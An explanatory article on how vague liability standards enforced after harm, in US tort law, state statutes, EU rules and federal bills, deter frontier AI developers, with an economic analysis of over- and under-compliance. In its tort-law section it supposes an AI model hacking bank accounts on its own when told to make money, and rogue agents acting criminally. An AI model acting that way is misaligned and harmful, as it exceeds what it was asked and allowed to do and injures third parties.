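# Vague legal standards enforced after harm as a deterrent for frontier AI developers

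## What is a vague standard enforced after the fact, and where do AI developers face one?

A vague standard is a legal duty stated in general terms, such as "reasonable care", and courts decide case by case what it requires. Drivers, surgeons and chemical companies all have duties of this kind. No statute lists what reasonable care requires of a driver on a wet road at dusk, so a judge or jury decides afterward, usually because someone was hurt. In the United States, the same general duty covers frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It is the main law that applies to much of the physical harm their models could cause.

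People who favour this arrangement rely on deterrence, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money preventing it. But a company that cannot tell how much prevention the courts will demand may spend a great deal to be safe, or may decide that the demand is too unpredictable to be worth meeting. Economists judge both reactions against the level of care at which one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm. Taking more care than that is called over-compliance, and taking less is called under-compliance.

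### Wording and timing

A precise rule, the opposite of a vague standard, is a duty whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, such as a requirement to run a named test before release. Either kind of duty can be enforced ex post or ex ante. Ex post enforcement judges and penalises conduct after it has happened, usually after harm, while ex ante regulation sets requirements that apply, and that officials check, before harm occurs. AI law and the current proposals for it contain all four combinations of vague or precise with ex post or ex ante, though people tend to conflate "vague" with "ex post" because an ordinary negligence lawsuit is both.

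*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a vague duty enforced after harm. A company releases a powerful model without looking carefully at how people might misuse it. Within months a criminal uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage, and a jury has to decide whether the company's precautions were adequate.

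California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A company that reports on day 20 has broken a precise rule, but the penalty still comes after the violation.

A vague standard can also apply before release. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block certain models judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). "Unsafe" is as general as "reasonable", but the decision would come before the model reached the public.

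The European Union's AI Act includes a precise ex ante requirement. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 computing operations, whether or not the model has harmed anyone.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that enforcement after the fact has two triggers. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a requirement even if no harm followed, but courts award damages only once somebody has suffered an injury.

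### Four things a developer may not know

Suppose the company in the worm example had been more careful, spending a month testing the model's hacking skills and adding filters to block requests for malicious code. Before release, its managers ask the lawyers what the company would owe if a criminal used the model to write a worm anyway. The lawyers cannot say, for four reasons.

AI developers do not know where a court would set the standard. A month of testing might be enough, or a court might decide that reasonable care required outside testers and a gradual release, starting with trusted users. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the question is harder for AI because there is no single, authoritative federal standard to compare a company's conduct with.

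Even a developer that knew the standard could not be sure that the court would judge the facts correctly. Jurors who have heard about the worm may underrate the developer's testing, or an expert witness may misread the test logs. A careless company may also persuade the court that it was careful. Precise rules reduce these errors, but a court can get the facts wrong under any rule.

Then somebody has to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. When a public agency enforces the standard, it is uncertain which cases the agency will pursue. Under targeted enforcement, the likelihood of a case rises with the size of the violation, so a developer is fairly safe after a small lapse but not after a gross one.

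The last unknown is the size of the award. Under full damages, a company found careless pays for all the harm, while under incremental damages it pays only for the harm that due care would have avoided, which may be far less. If the conduct was reckless or malicious, a court may add punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges also sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate". Nor can a court collect more than a company has, and lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award.

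A small formula keeps the four apart. Let *p* be the chance that the harm happens, *s* the chance that somebody then sues, *q* the chance that the court finds the company careless, and *D* the average award if it does. The company's expected bill is

*p* × *s* × *q* × *D*.

With invented figures of a 1 in 100 chance of the harm (*p*), a 50% chance of a suit (*s*), a 40% chance of losing it (*q*) and a $500 million award, the company's expected liability is $1 million. *q* reflects uncertainty about both the standard and the facts. More testing lowers *p*, and it also lowers *q* if the court gives credit for it. But a company can also reduce its expected liability without making anyone safer by lowering *s*, for instance by leaving less evidence.

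### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. WSHB's *Algorithmic Harm and Generative AI Tort Exposure*, a law firm's note on suits against chatbot makers, lists four elements that a person who sues must prove. The developer owed the victim a duty of care (duty), it fell short of that duty (breach), the failure caused the injury (causation), and the law compensates that kind of injury (damages). The vague standard applies to breach, though duty and causation are not clear-cut for AI either.

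Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however careful the defendant was. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. They decide whether an activity belongs on the list by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large, but they don't treat it as likely. Courts hesitate to add to the list, and they typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that is no longer in its possession.

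Product liability law covers harm from defective products. The law firm Anderson Kill sorts claims by whether the maker built the product incorrectly, designed it incorrectly, or failed to give adequate warnings. Textbooks often call this liability strict, but Van der Merwe and colleagues regard it as a mixture of strict liability and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Design claims often depend on whether a safer design was reasonable, which is a vague standard.

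Product liability first requires that an AI model count as a product. In 2024, the most common view was that software did not count unless it came inside a physical product. That view is shifting. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia*, a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, the court let a product liability claim go ahead.

Under true strict liability, victims do not have to prove a defect. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model bill that would hold a frontier AI developer to this standard for all catastrophic harm its model causes. Under a defect test, a plaintiff who cannot find a defect loses, and finding one is expensive in a system that even its makers understand poorly.

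### The duty of care in American common law

American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, comes mostly from judges' decisions, and each state has its own version. It applies to AI without a new statute. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never signed a contract with it or used its product. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the advance regulation of frontier models "anemic" and concludes that, until that changes, the common law of torts will largely govern frontier AI.

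The duty's requirements for a developer are much less clear. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss two cases besides the criminal's worm. In one, researchers ask a model to write a worm for a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. In the other, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. They find it plausible that the developer is liable in all three cases. The escaped worm seems easiest to fit into established law, because the company's own staff set off the harm on its premises.

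The case of the criminal's worm is harder because someone other than the developer chose to do the harm. Courts usually treat misuse by a third party as breaking the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Public warnings by AI experts and by the developers themselves make it difficult to call such misuse unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a pliable idea that courts sometimes use to reject claims they think undesirable for other reasons. Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, and states differ on the makers' responsibility for mass shootings. States could split over AI in the same way, and a developer would then face different standards in different states for the same model.

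Negligence law protects bodies and property broadly but money and feelings only in part, so some harms may fall outside the duty altogether. Ramakrishnan urges courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. A second proposal would let the plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. Both proposals would change the law, so they roughly show its current limits. The main federal hacking statute does not cover these cases, because it requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when a program acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says an agent might act in ways that would be criminal in a person and yet "no one could be liable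 under current law", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

Courts could in principle resolve this uncertainty one judgment at a time, but the process is slow. Years can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, and the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then, which leaves no precedent. In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. In October 2026, Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, still found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or on how careful a developer has to be. Suits against chatbot makers have begun to produce rulings, but mostly about harm to the chatbots' own users.

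Ramakrishnan still sees the generality of negligence as a strength. A model can act as a tool, a speaker or an agent in almost any trade, and a duty stated in general terms can cover uses that no rule-writer thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a court can judge each case on its merits after the event, whereas a regulator has to keep its requirements up to date with a technology that companies understand better than it does. Both works call for ex ante regulation alongside lawsuits.

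### State statutes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Several of those duties are precise. A developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours.

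The requirements for the framework's content are looser. The statute lists topics to cover, including how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The company chooses its own tests and thresholds, but it must then follow the framework it wrote. The duty to have a framework is therefore clear, while the developer has wide freedom over how demanding to make it. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is vaguer still, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general enforces these duties and can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives people injured in a catastrophe no new claim for damages, so they would have to rely on the common law.

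New York's legislature passed a vague standard for frontier AI developers and later removed it. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, forbade developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would follow, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the more precise requirements that developers publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

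Illinois has a frontier AI statute as well. Bills there, in New York and in other states would go further and treat an AI system as a defective product if it is unreasonably dangerous or comes without adequate warnings, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*

The state statutes also affect negligence suits under the common law. When a defendant has broken a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They also give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry standards. Unless a legislature has provided otherwise, van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A developer that ignores its own published framework therefore gives future plaintiffs evidence against it, and even a developer that meets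 every deadline in SB 53 can lose a negligence suit.

A legislature can change that balance with a safe harbour, protection from liability for firms that meet stated conditions. Some of the state frameworks in MultiState's survey offer a safe harbour to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, such as those in the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

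### The European Union

Europe starts with regulation, through the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave (adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

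The duties apply before any harm, but much of their wording is vague. Evaluations must reflect "the state of the art", cybersecurity must be "adequate", and incident reports must come "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes some of these requirements more specific. For incident reports, it sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser categories of harm. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance some other way and face more uncertainty.

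The EU also proposed two instruments on damages but adopted only one. The Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sue under national negligence law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Each member state's own law therefore still determines how careful a developer must be to avoid liability for negligence.

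The EU did pass the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question American courts are still arguing over. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, which is again a standard in general words. Courts may order the maker to disclose evidence, and they may presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so a company could not claim under the directive if a rogue model wrecked its servers.

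### Federal proposals in the United States

No federal statute yet sets a liability rule for frontier AI developers, and the Trump administration has argued that the country does not need one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that companies must disclose incidents immediately and take "swift, decisive action" to remedy the harm, and that it would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action". It did not specify the consequences.

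Several proposals in Congress would write a vague duty into federal law. One is the Senate bill that includes a power to block releases, which is being negotiated by Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan reports that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September.

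Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. On 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the bill as upcoming. Later that day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the two senators had introduced it, with criminal as well as civil liability. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

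Rep. Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act takes the opposite approach, strict liability. It would hold developers responsible for harm by their AI agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) describes its purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue. If Congress passed it, developers would no longer have to guess where a court would set the standard of care, though they still wouldn't know whether anyone would sue or for how much.

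Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the newer SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in the first week of December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also impose a good deal of control before any harm occurs, including government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

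The AI LEAD Act of 2025 uses product liability instead. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would let the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers on grounds that include defective design and failure to warn.

Other bills rely mainly on regulators. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would apply the main state duties nationwide. It would require large developers to publish and follow plans against catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)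 from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. They also differ on preemption, meaning whether a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Senate negotiators' bill would override state AI laws. The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER texts would leave stronger state laws in force, so a developer could satisfy a new federal regulator and still face a stricter duty in a state court.

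## Why can legal uncertainty produce both too much care and too little?

Uncertainty about the legal standard can push a developer's care below or above the level that is worth its cost. Extra testing lowers the damages a developer expects to pay by making both harm and a finding of carelessness less likely. The developer expects to escape paying for some of the harm it causes, so it undervalues the reduction in harm, which leads toward too little care. It also gains from better odds in court, which don't benefit victims, and this leads toward too much care.

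John Calfee and Richard Craswell worked out when each distortion outweighs the other. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) is written for lawyers. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the mathematics, and a journal version followed in 1986. The economist Steven Shavell reached a similar conclusion separately.

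### The trade-off in one formula

In the model, a firm chooses one number, *x*, the risk that its activity imposes on other people. A higher risk is cheaper for the firm, which can test less or release sooner. Three quantities depend on *x*:

- *B*(*x*) is the firm's private benefit from running the risk. It rises with *x*, but by less and less.
- *L*(*x*) is the expected harm to other people, which also rises with *x*.
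- *F*(*x*) is the chance that the court's standard turns out stricter than *x*, which makes the firm liable.

A prime marks a rate of change, so *L*′(*x*) is the extra expected harm from a little more risk. The best level of risk for society, *x*∗, is where *B*′(*x*∗) = *L*′(*x*∗), meaning that a little more risk would increase the firm's benefit and the expected harm to everyone else by the same amount.

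If the firm knows that the court will set the standard at *x*∗, it chooses *x*∗. More care would not reduce its damages, which are already zero, and less care would make it liable. This holds under both full and incremental damages.

Now suppose that the firm knows only the odds. Under full damages its expected payoff is *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*), and a little more risk changes that payoff by

*B*′(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*).

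At *x*∗ the firm's extra benefit equals the extra harm, so *L*′ can replace *B*′, and the expression becomes

[1 − *F*(*x*∗)] *L*′(*x*∗) − *F*′(*x*∗) *L*(*x*∗).

If the result is negative, the firm gains by cutting its risk below *x*∗, which is over-compliance. If it is positive, the firm gains by raising its risk above *x*∗, which is under-compliance. The firm chooses *x*∗ only if the two terms happen to be equal.

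The first term comes from the chance of escaping liability, 1 − *F*. Suppose that a precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm and that the firm has an even chance of winning in court. The precaution saves the firm only $5 million in expected damages, so the firm will refuse to spend $8 million on it, although society would gain. Criminals who will probably not be caught are hard to deter for the same reason.

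The second term is the firm's gain from making it more likely to escape liability. *F*′ measures how fast the chance of liability falls as the firm takes more care, and *L* is the full amount the firm avoids paying if it escapes. If *L* is large and a little more care greatly reduces the chance of liability, the firm will pay for precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Calfee and Craswell observe that older deterrence theorists missed this term, apparently because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on how hard the authorities looked and not on how badly the defendant behaved.

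Under incremental damages, the second term disappears. If the court settles on a standard *z*, a firm that falls short of it pays *L*(*x*) − *L*(*z*), which is almost nothing when the shortfall is tiny. A firm near the standard therefore gains nothing by improving its odds of meeting it. The remaining term, [1 − *F*(*x*∗)]*L*′(*x*∗), can never be negative, so incremental damages lead to under-compliance whenever the firm has some chance of escaping liability.

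### An illustration with invented numbers

A developer's model might cause a disaster that does $10 billion of damage. Lowering the risk from 1% to *x* costs $100 million × ln(1%/*x*), so each halving costs about $69 million. Letting the risk rise above 1% saves money by the same formula. At 1%, removing one hundredth of a percentage point of risk costs about $1 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm, so 1% is the best level for society. In this example, somebody always sues after a disaster, and the developer can pay the full $10 billion.

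The standard that courts apply follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 1%, so they are right on average. The standard deviation measures the legal uncertainty, and the courts' standard falls within one standard deviation of 1% about two thirds of the time.

A developer that runs the optimal risk then has a 50% chance of being liable. Its expected harm is $100 million, and each further percentage point of risk adds another $100 million. With a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the first term of the formula is $50 million per percentage point and the second is about $80 million. The result is about −$30 million, so the developer takes too much care. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the second term falls to about $40 million and the result is about +$10 million, so the developer takes too little care. The result changes sign at a standard deviation of about 0.8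 points.

| Standard deviation of the court's standard, in percentage points | Risk chosen under full damages | Chance that the court upholds that choice | Risk chosen under incremental damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.85% | 93% | 1.12% |
| 0.25 | 0.82% | 77% | 1.23% |
| 0.5 | 0.90% | 58% | 1.34% |
| 1 | 1.06% | 48% | 1.47% |

Under full damages, care first rises with uncertainty and then falls. When the standards a court might apply are close together, a small extra precaution is enough to meet most of them, so it is worth taking to reduce the risk of a $10 billion judgment. The same precaution barely changes the odds of liability when the possible standards are far apart, so the developer has less reason to take it.

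Calfee and Craswell's simulations show the same pattern. In one, the best level of risk is 500 on an arbitrary scale. The firm's choice falls to 407 as the standard deviation rises from 1 to 100, returns to 500 at a standard deviation of 400, and reaches 626 at 1,000.

Gabriel Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that even small errors, equally likely in both directions, substantially distort the choice of care. The table supports this, since a standard deviation of a quarter of a point changes the risk by 18%. But society loses little in this example, because the developer's extra precautions cost about $20 million and prevent about $18 million of expected harm. Near the best level of care, a precaution that is not quite worth its cost still prevents harm worth most of that cost. A policymaker who thinks the courts undervalue catastrophic harm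 might gladly accept that loss.

### Why opposite errors do not cancel

A court that is too strict as often as it is too lenient can still change a firm's incentives, although the legal scholar Richard Posner suggested in a 1977 textbook that errors in setting the standard matter only if they are biased. The firm responds to how much a little more care improves its odds of avoiding liability, rather than to the average standard, and that improvement can be large even when the errors are balanced.

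Calfee and Craswell prove this geometrically. When harm is a fixed loss that happens with probability *x*, the test for over-compliance reduces to comparing 1 − *F*(*x*∗) with *x*∗ × *F*′(*x*∗). If the bell curve *F*′ is centred on *x*∗, the first quantity is one half. The second is the area of a rectangle as wide as *x*∗ and as tall as the curve's peak. The left half of the curve, whose area is also one half, fits inside that rectangle without filling it, so the second quantity is larger and the firm takes too much care.

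The argument fails if part of the curve lies below zero, because the rectangle stops there. This is why the last row of the table shows too little care. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about 16% of the curve lies below zero, which means that a court would condemn a developer whose model carried no risk, and no real court would do that. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) makes the same objection to Calfee and Craswell's widest distributions and finds that almost all their cases of too little care depend on those distributions.

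Too much care is not necessarily the normal result. If the best level of risk is 1%, a court can be too strict by at most one percentage point, but it can be too lenient by many. If courts' errors instead multiply or divide the best level by some factor, a standard of 2% is as likely as one of 0.5%, and no standard falls below zero. With the costs from the illustration, the developer then takes too much care if the typical error (one standard deviation) is smaller than a factor of about 2.2, and too little if it is larger. With a typical error of a factor of 4.5, the developer chooses a risk of about 1.22%, which is above the best level of 1%.

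Calfee and Craswell reach the compatible conclusion that too little care is most likely where the best precautions would nearly eliminate the risk, as they might for a catastrophe. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) summarizes the theory as showing that the tendency towards too much care generally dominates unless the errors vary a great deal. It adds that nobody at the time had evidence on how large courts' errors are or how firms respond to them. Courts have decided so few cases about frontier models that no one can yet say whether courts' standards will differ by a factor of two or of five.

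A firm's attitude to risk also affects how much care it takes. In the basic model, the firm cares only about averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. A risk-averse firm would pay more than $100 million to avoid the gamble. Calfee and Craswell show that, under full damages, risk aversion gives the firm a further reason to lower its chance of being liable, so it takes more care than the basic model predicts. Economists usually treat large companies as risk-neutral because shareholders can spread their money across many firms. That assumption fits less well where one judgment could ruin the company, but insolvency also caps what the company can lose, which weakens its incentive to take care.

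Some factors only raise the chance that a developer escapes liability. Many courts reduce or refuse damages when the victim was also careless, for example by ignoring a warning. This defence lowers expected damages however careful the developer is, so it pushes towards too little care. A low chance of being sued has the same effect if it does not depend on the developer's care. But the chance of a suit may also fall as care rises, because victims with weak cases will not pay for a lawyer, and Schwartz notes that this gives a firm another reason to be careful.

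This assumes that a firm can adjust its care by degrees. Schwartz contrasts it with models in which the firm simply obeys or disobeys, where wrongful condemnations and wrongful acquittals both reduce obedience. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to hire outside testers. If courts were perfect, hiring them would cut its chance of liability from 100% to zero. If courts condemn 20% of the developers that hire testers and excuse 30% of those that do not, hiring them cuts the chance only from 70% to 20%. These errors halve the benefit of obeying, and since the developer cannot do more than obey, it cannot take excessive care. Most safety decisions involve both kinds of choice, because a company first decides whether to run a test and then how thoroughly to run it.

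### Which damages do courts really award?

The case for over-compliance assumes that a negligent defendant pays for all the harm that follows, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. In 1989 the legal scholar Marcel Kahan argued that economists were wrong to assume this, because negligence law makes a defendant pay only for harm that its negligence caused. Kahan's *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* gives the example of a sports ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot fence but built a nine-foot one. If a ball flies over at nine and a half feet and hits somebody, the owner is liable. If the ball flies over at twelve feet, the owner owes nothing, because a ten-foot fence would not have stopped it either.

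Kahan, as Schwartz recounts, extended the argument to standards that are too strict. Suppose ten feet is the best height but every court mistakenly demands eleven. The owner still builds ten, because the eleventh foot would save him only the damages for balls that fly between ten and eleven feet high, and it costs more than the injuries it would prevent. A standard that is too strict therefore does not lead to too much care, although one that is too lenient can still lead to too little, as in Calfee and Craswell's analysis of incremental damages. If courts always applied Kahan's rule, vague standards would make developers less careful, and the last column of the table would describe them.

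Scholars disagree about how often courts apply this rule. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, treats it as the ordinary common-law rule and concludes that it greatly weakens the incentive to take excessive care. Schwartz thinks courts probably follow it when they can separate the harm that proper care would have prevented from the rest, and award full damages when they cannot. Courts can separate the two when the answer depends on a ball's height, which is easy to judge. When a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the accident might have happened even at a lawful speed, but courts often ignore that probability.

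*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) is more specific about the exceptions. Courts generally do not reduce the award if proper care would have led to a different kind of accident or to different victims, or if the defendant can show only that a similar accident might have happened anyway.

Both situations could arise after the same AI disaster. Suppose a criminal has used a model to write a computer worm, and the court decides the developer should have installed a filter against requests for malicious code. The court may be able to tell from the logs whether the filter would have caught the criminal's requests. If it would not have, the case resembles the twelve-foot ball, and the developer should pay nothing for the missing filter. But suppose the developer instead skipped a month of testing that would have lowered the risk of such a worm from 1.3% to 1%. The court could not tell from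 any log whether the testing would have prevented this worm. On Craswell's account, the developer would usually pay for all the harm, so it would have an incentive to take too much care.

A strict court might instead find the developer not liable. In an ordinary civil case the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury, a threshold of 50%. If the risk of a worm is 1.3% and the missing month of testing accounts for 0.3 percentage points of it, the chance that the missing testing caused a given worm is only 23%, so the plaintiff would lose. Under this rule a developer avoids liability until its risk is at least twice the legal standard, so the developer in the illustration would run a risk of almost 2% even if it knew that the standard was 1%. Ben-Shahar calls this the problem of "recurring misses", in which a party whose share of the blame always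 stays below the threshold has no incentive to take care. Much of the effect of a vague standard on AI developers therefore depends on how courts handle proof of causation, which the words "reasonable care" do not specify.

Hylton (2015) further qualifies Kahan's result in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, finding that a negligence rule can still lead to too much or too little care once the analysis accounts for causation. The outcome depends on the probability of the outside events that determine whether carelessness leads to harm.

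### Correcting the size of the award

The traditional remedy for imperfect enforcement is to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment. If only one violator in four is punished, that violator should pay four times the harm. Jeremy Bentham stated a version of the idea two centuries ago, the economist Gary Becker made it prominent in 1968, and some American judges have cited it as a reason for punitive damages. The remedy is correct if the defendant's conduct doesn't affect the chance of punishment. When better conduct lowers that chance, multiplying full damages in this way makes the penalty too large.

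Craswell shows why with the example of a firm whose activity has a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste. A leak would cause $6 million of damage, or $5 million if the firm takes a precaution, so the precaution prevents $10,000 of expected harm. Suppose the firm has a 25% chance of being held liable for a leak without the precaution and a 10% chance with it. Its expected liability is then $15,000 without the precaution and $5,000 with it. The $10,000 saving equals the expected harm prevented, so the firm has the right incentive without a damages multiplier. If a court quadruples the damages to make up for the 25% chance of liability, the saving becomes $40,000, and the firm would pay up to that amount for a precaution that prevents $10,000 of expected harm.

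The right damages multiplier in this example depends on how much care lowers the chance of liability. If the precaution lowers it only from 25% to 20%, courts should double the damages. If the precaution lowers it from 25% to 5%, courts should award only 80% of the harm.

Calfee and Craswell's model leads to a general formula. With a constant multiplier *M*, the test at *x*∗ becomes [1 − *MF*(*x*∗)]*L*′(*x*∗) − *MF*′(*x*∗)*L*(*x*∗). Setting it to zero and solving for *M* gives

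*M* = *L*′(*x*∗) / [*F*(*x*∗)*L*′(*x*∗) + *F*′(*x*∗)*L*(*x*∗)].

The second term in the denominator makes this multiplier smaller than the traditional 1/*F*(*x*∗), and pushes it below one whenever full damages would already cause over-compliance. Under incremental damages the second term is absent, so the traditional multiplier is correct.

In the AI illustration, the chance of liability at the optimum is 50%, so the traditional multiplier is 2 at every level of uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correct multiplier for full damages is about 0.77. Doubling damages instead would reduce the risk to about 0.69%, and the developer would spend $37 million on precautions that prevent $31 million of expected harm. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the correct multiplier is about 1.1.

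The formula removes the incentive to move slightly away from *x*∗, but it does not rule out a large move, which matters when uncertainty is small. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the formula gives a multiplier of about 0.22. The developer would then do better to let the risk rise to about 4.5%, because it would save $150 million on precautions and expect to pay only $100 million in damages. Discounting damages to correct over-compliance is therefore risky where gross carelessness is possible.

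A court could instead calculate the multiplier separately for each defendant, though few if any legal systems do this. In the waste example, the firm without the precaution would get a multiplier of four and pay $24 million for a leak, and the firm with the precaution would get a multiplier of ten and pay $50 million. Both firms would have the right incentives in advance, because the larger multiplier exactly offsets the smaller chance of paying. But the more careful firm would pay about twice as much for a less harmful leak.

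Courts and legislatures can also change the standard instead of the multiplier. If the best risk is 1% but firms run 1.5%, Craswell suggests telling courts to demand 0.75%, which makes a firm at 1.5% more clearly liable and pushes it back towards 1%. This should help in most cases, but Calfee and Craswell found an exception under full damages. A firm whose risk is far above the standard may already be almost certain to lose. A stricter standard makes losing even more certain, so a little more care no longer improves the firm's odds, and it may take less.

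Each of these corrections requires a court to know how the chance of liability changes with care, which nobody knows for frontier AI. Courts need less information to use punitive damages for reckless conduct. Craswell explains that if courts never mistake a careful developer for a reckless one, the penalty for recklessness can be very high without inducing excessive care, because a careful developer never expects to pay it. But if careful developers fear such a mistake, a larger penalty strengthens their incentive to take too much care.

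### How likely is the developer to win?

Calfee and Craswell judge a firm's conduct against the best level of risk for society. Because nobody can estimate that level for many duties, Alex Raskolnikov, a tax scholar at Columbia, instead asks how likely the conduct is to be lawful. Companies and their lawyers already think in these terms. When an American tax lawyer writes that a deal "will" qualify for favourable treatment, the lawyer is about 85% to 95% confident that it will, and "should" means about 65% to 85%. Public companies rarely go ahead with a deal on advice weaker than "should".

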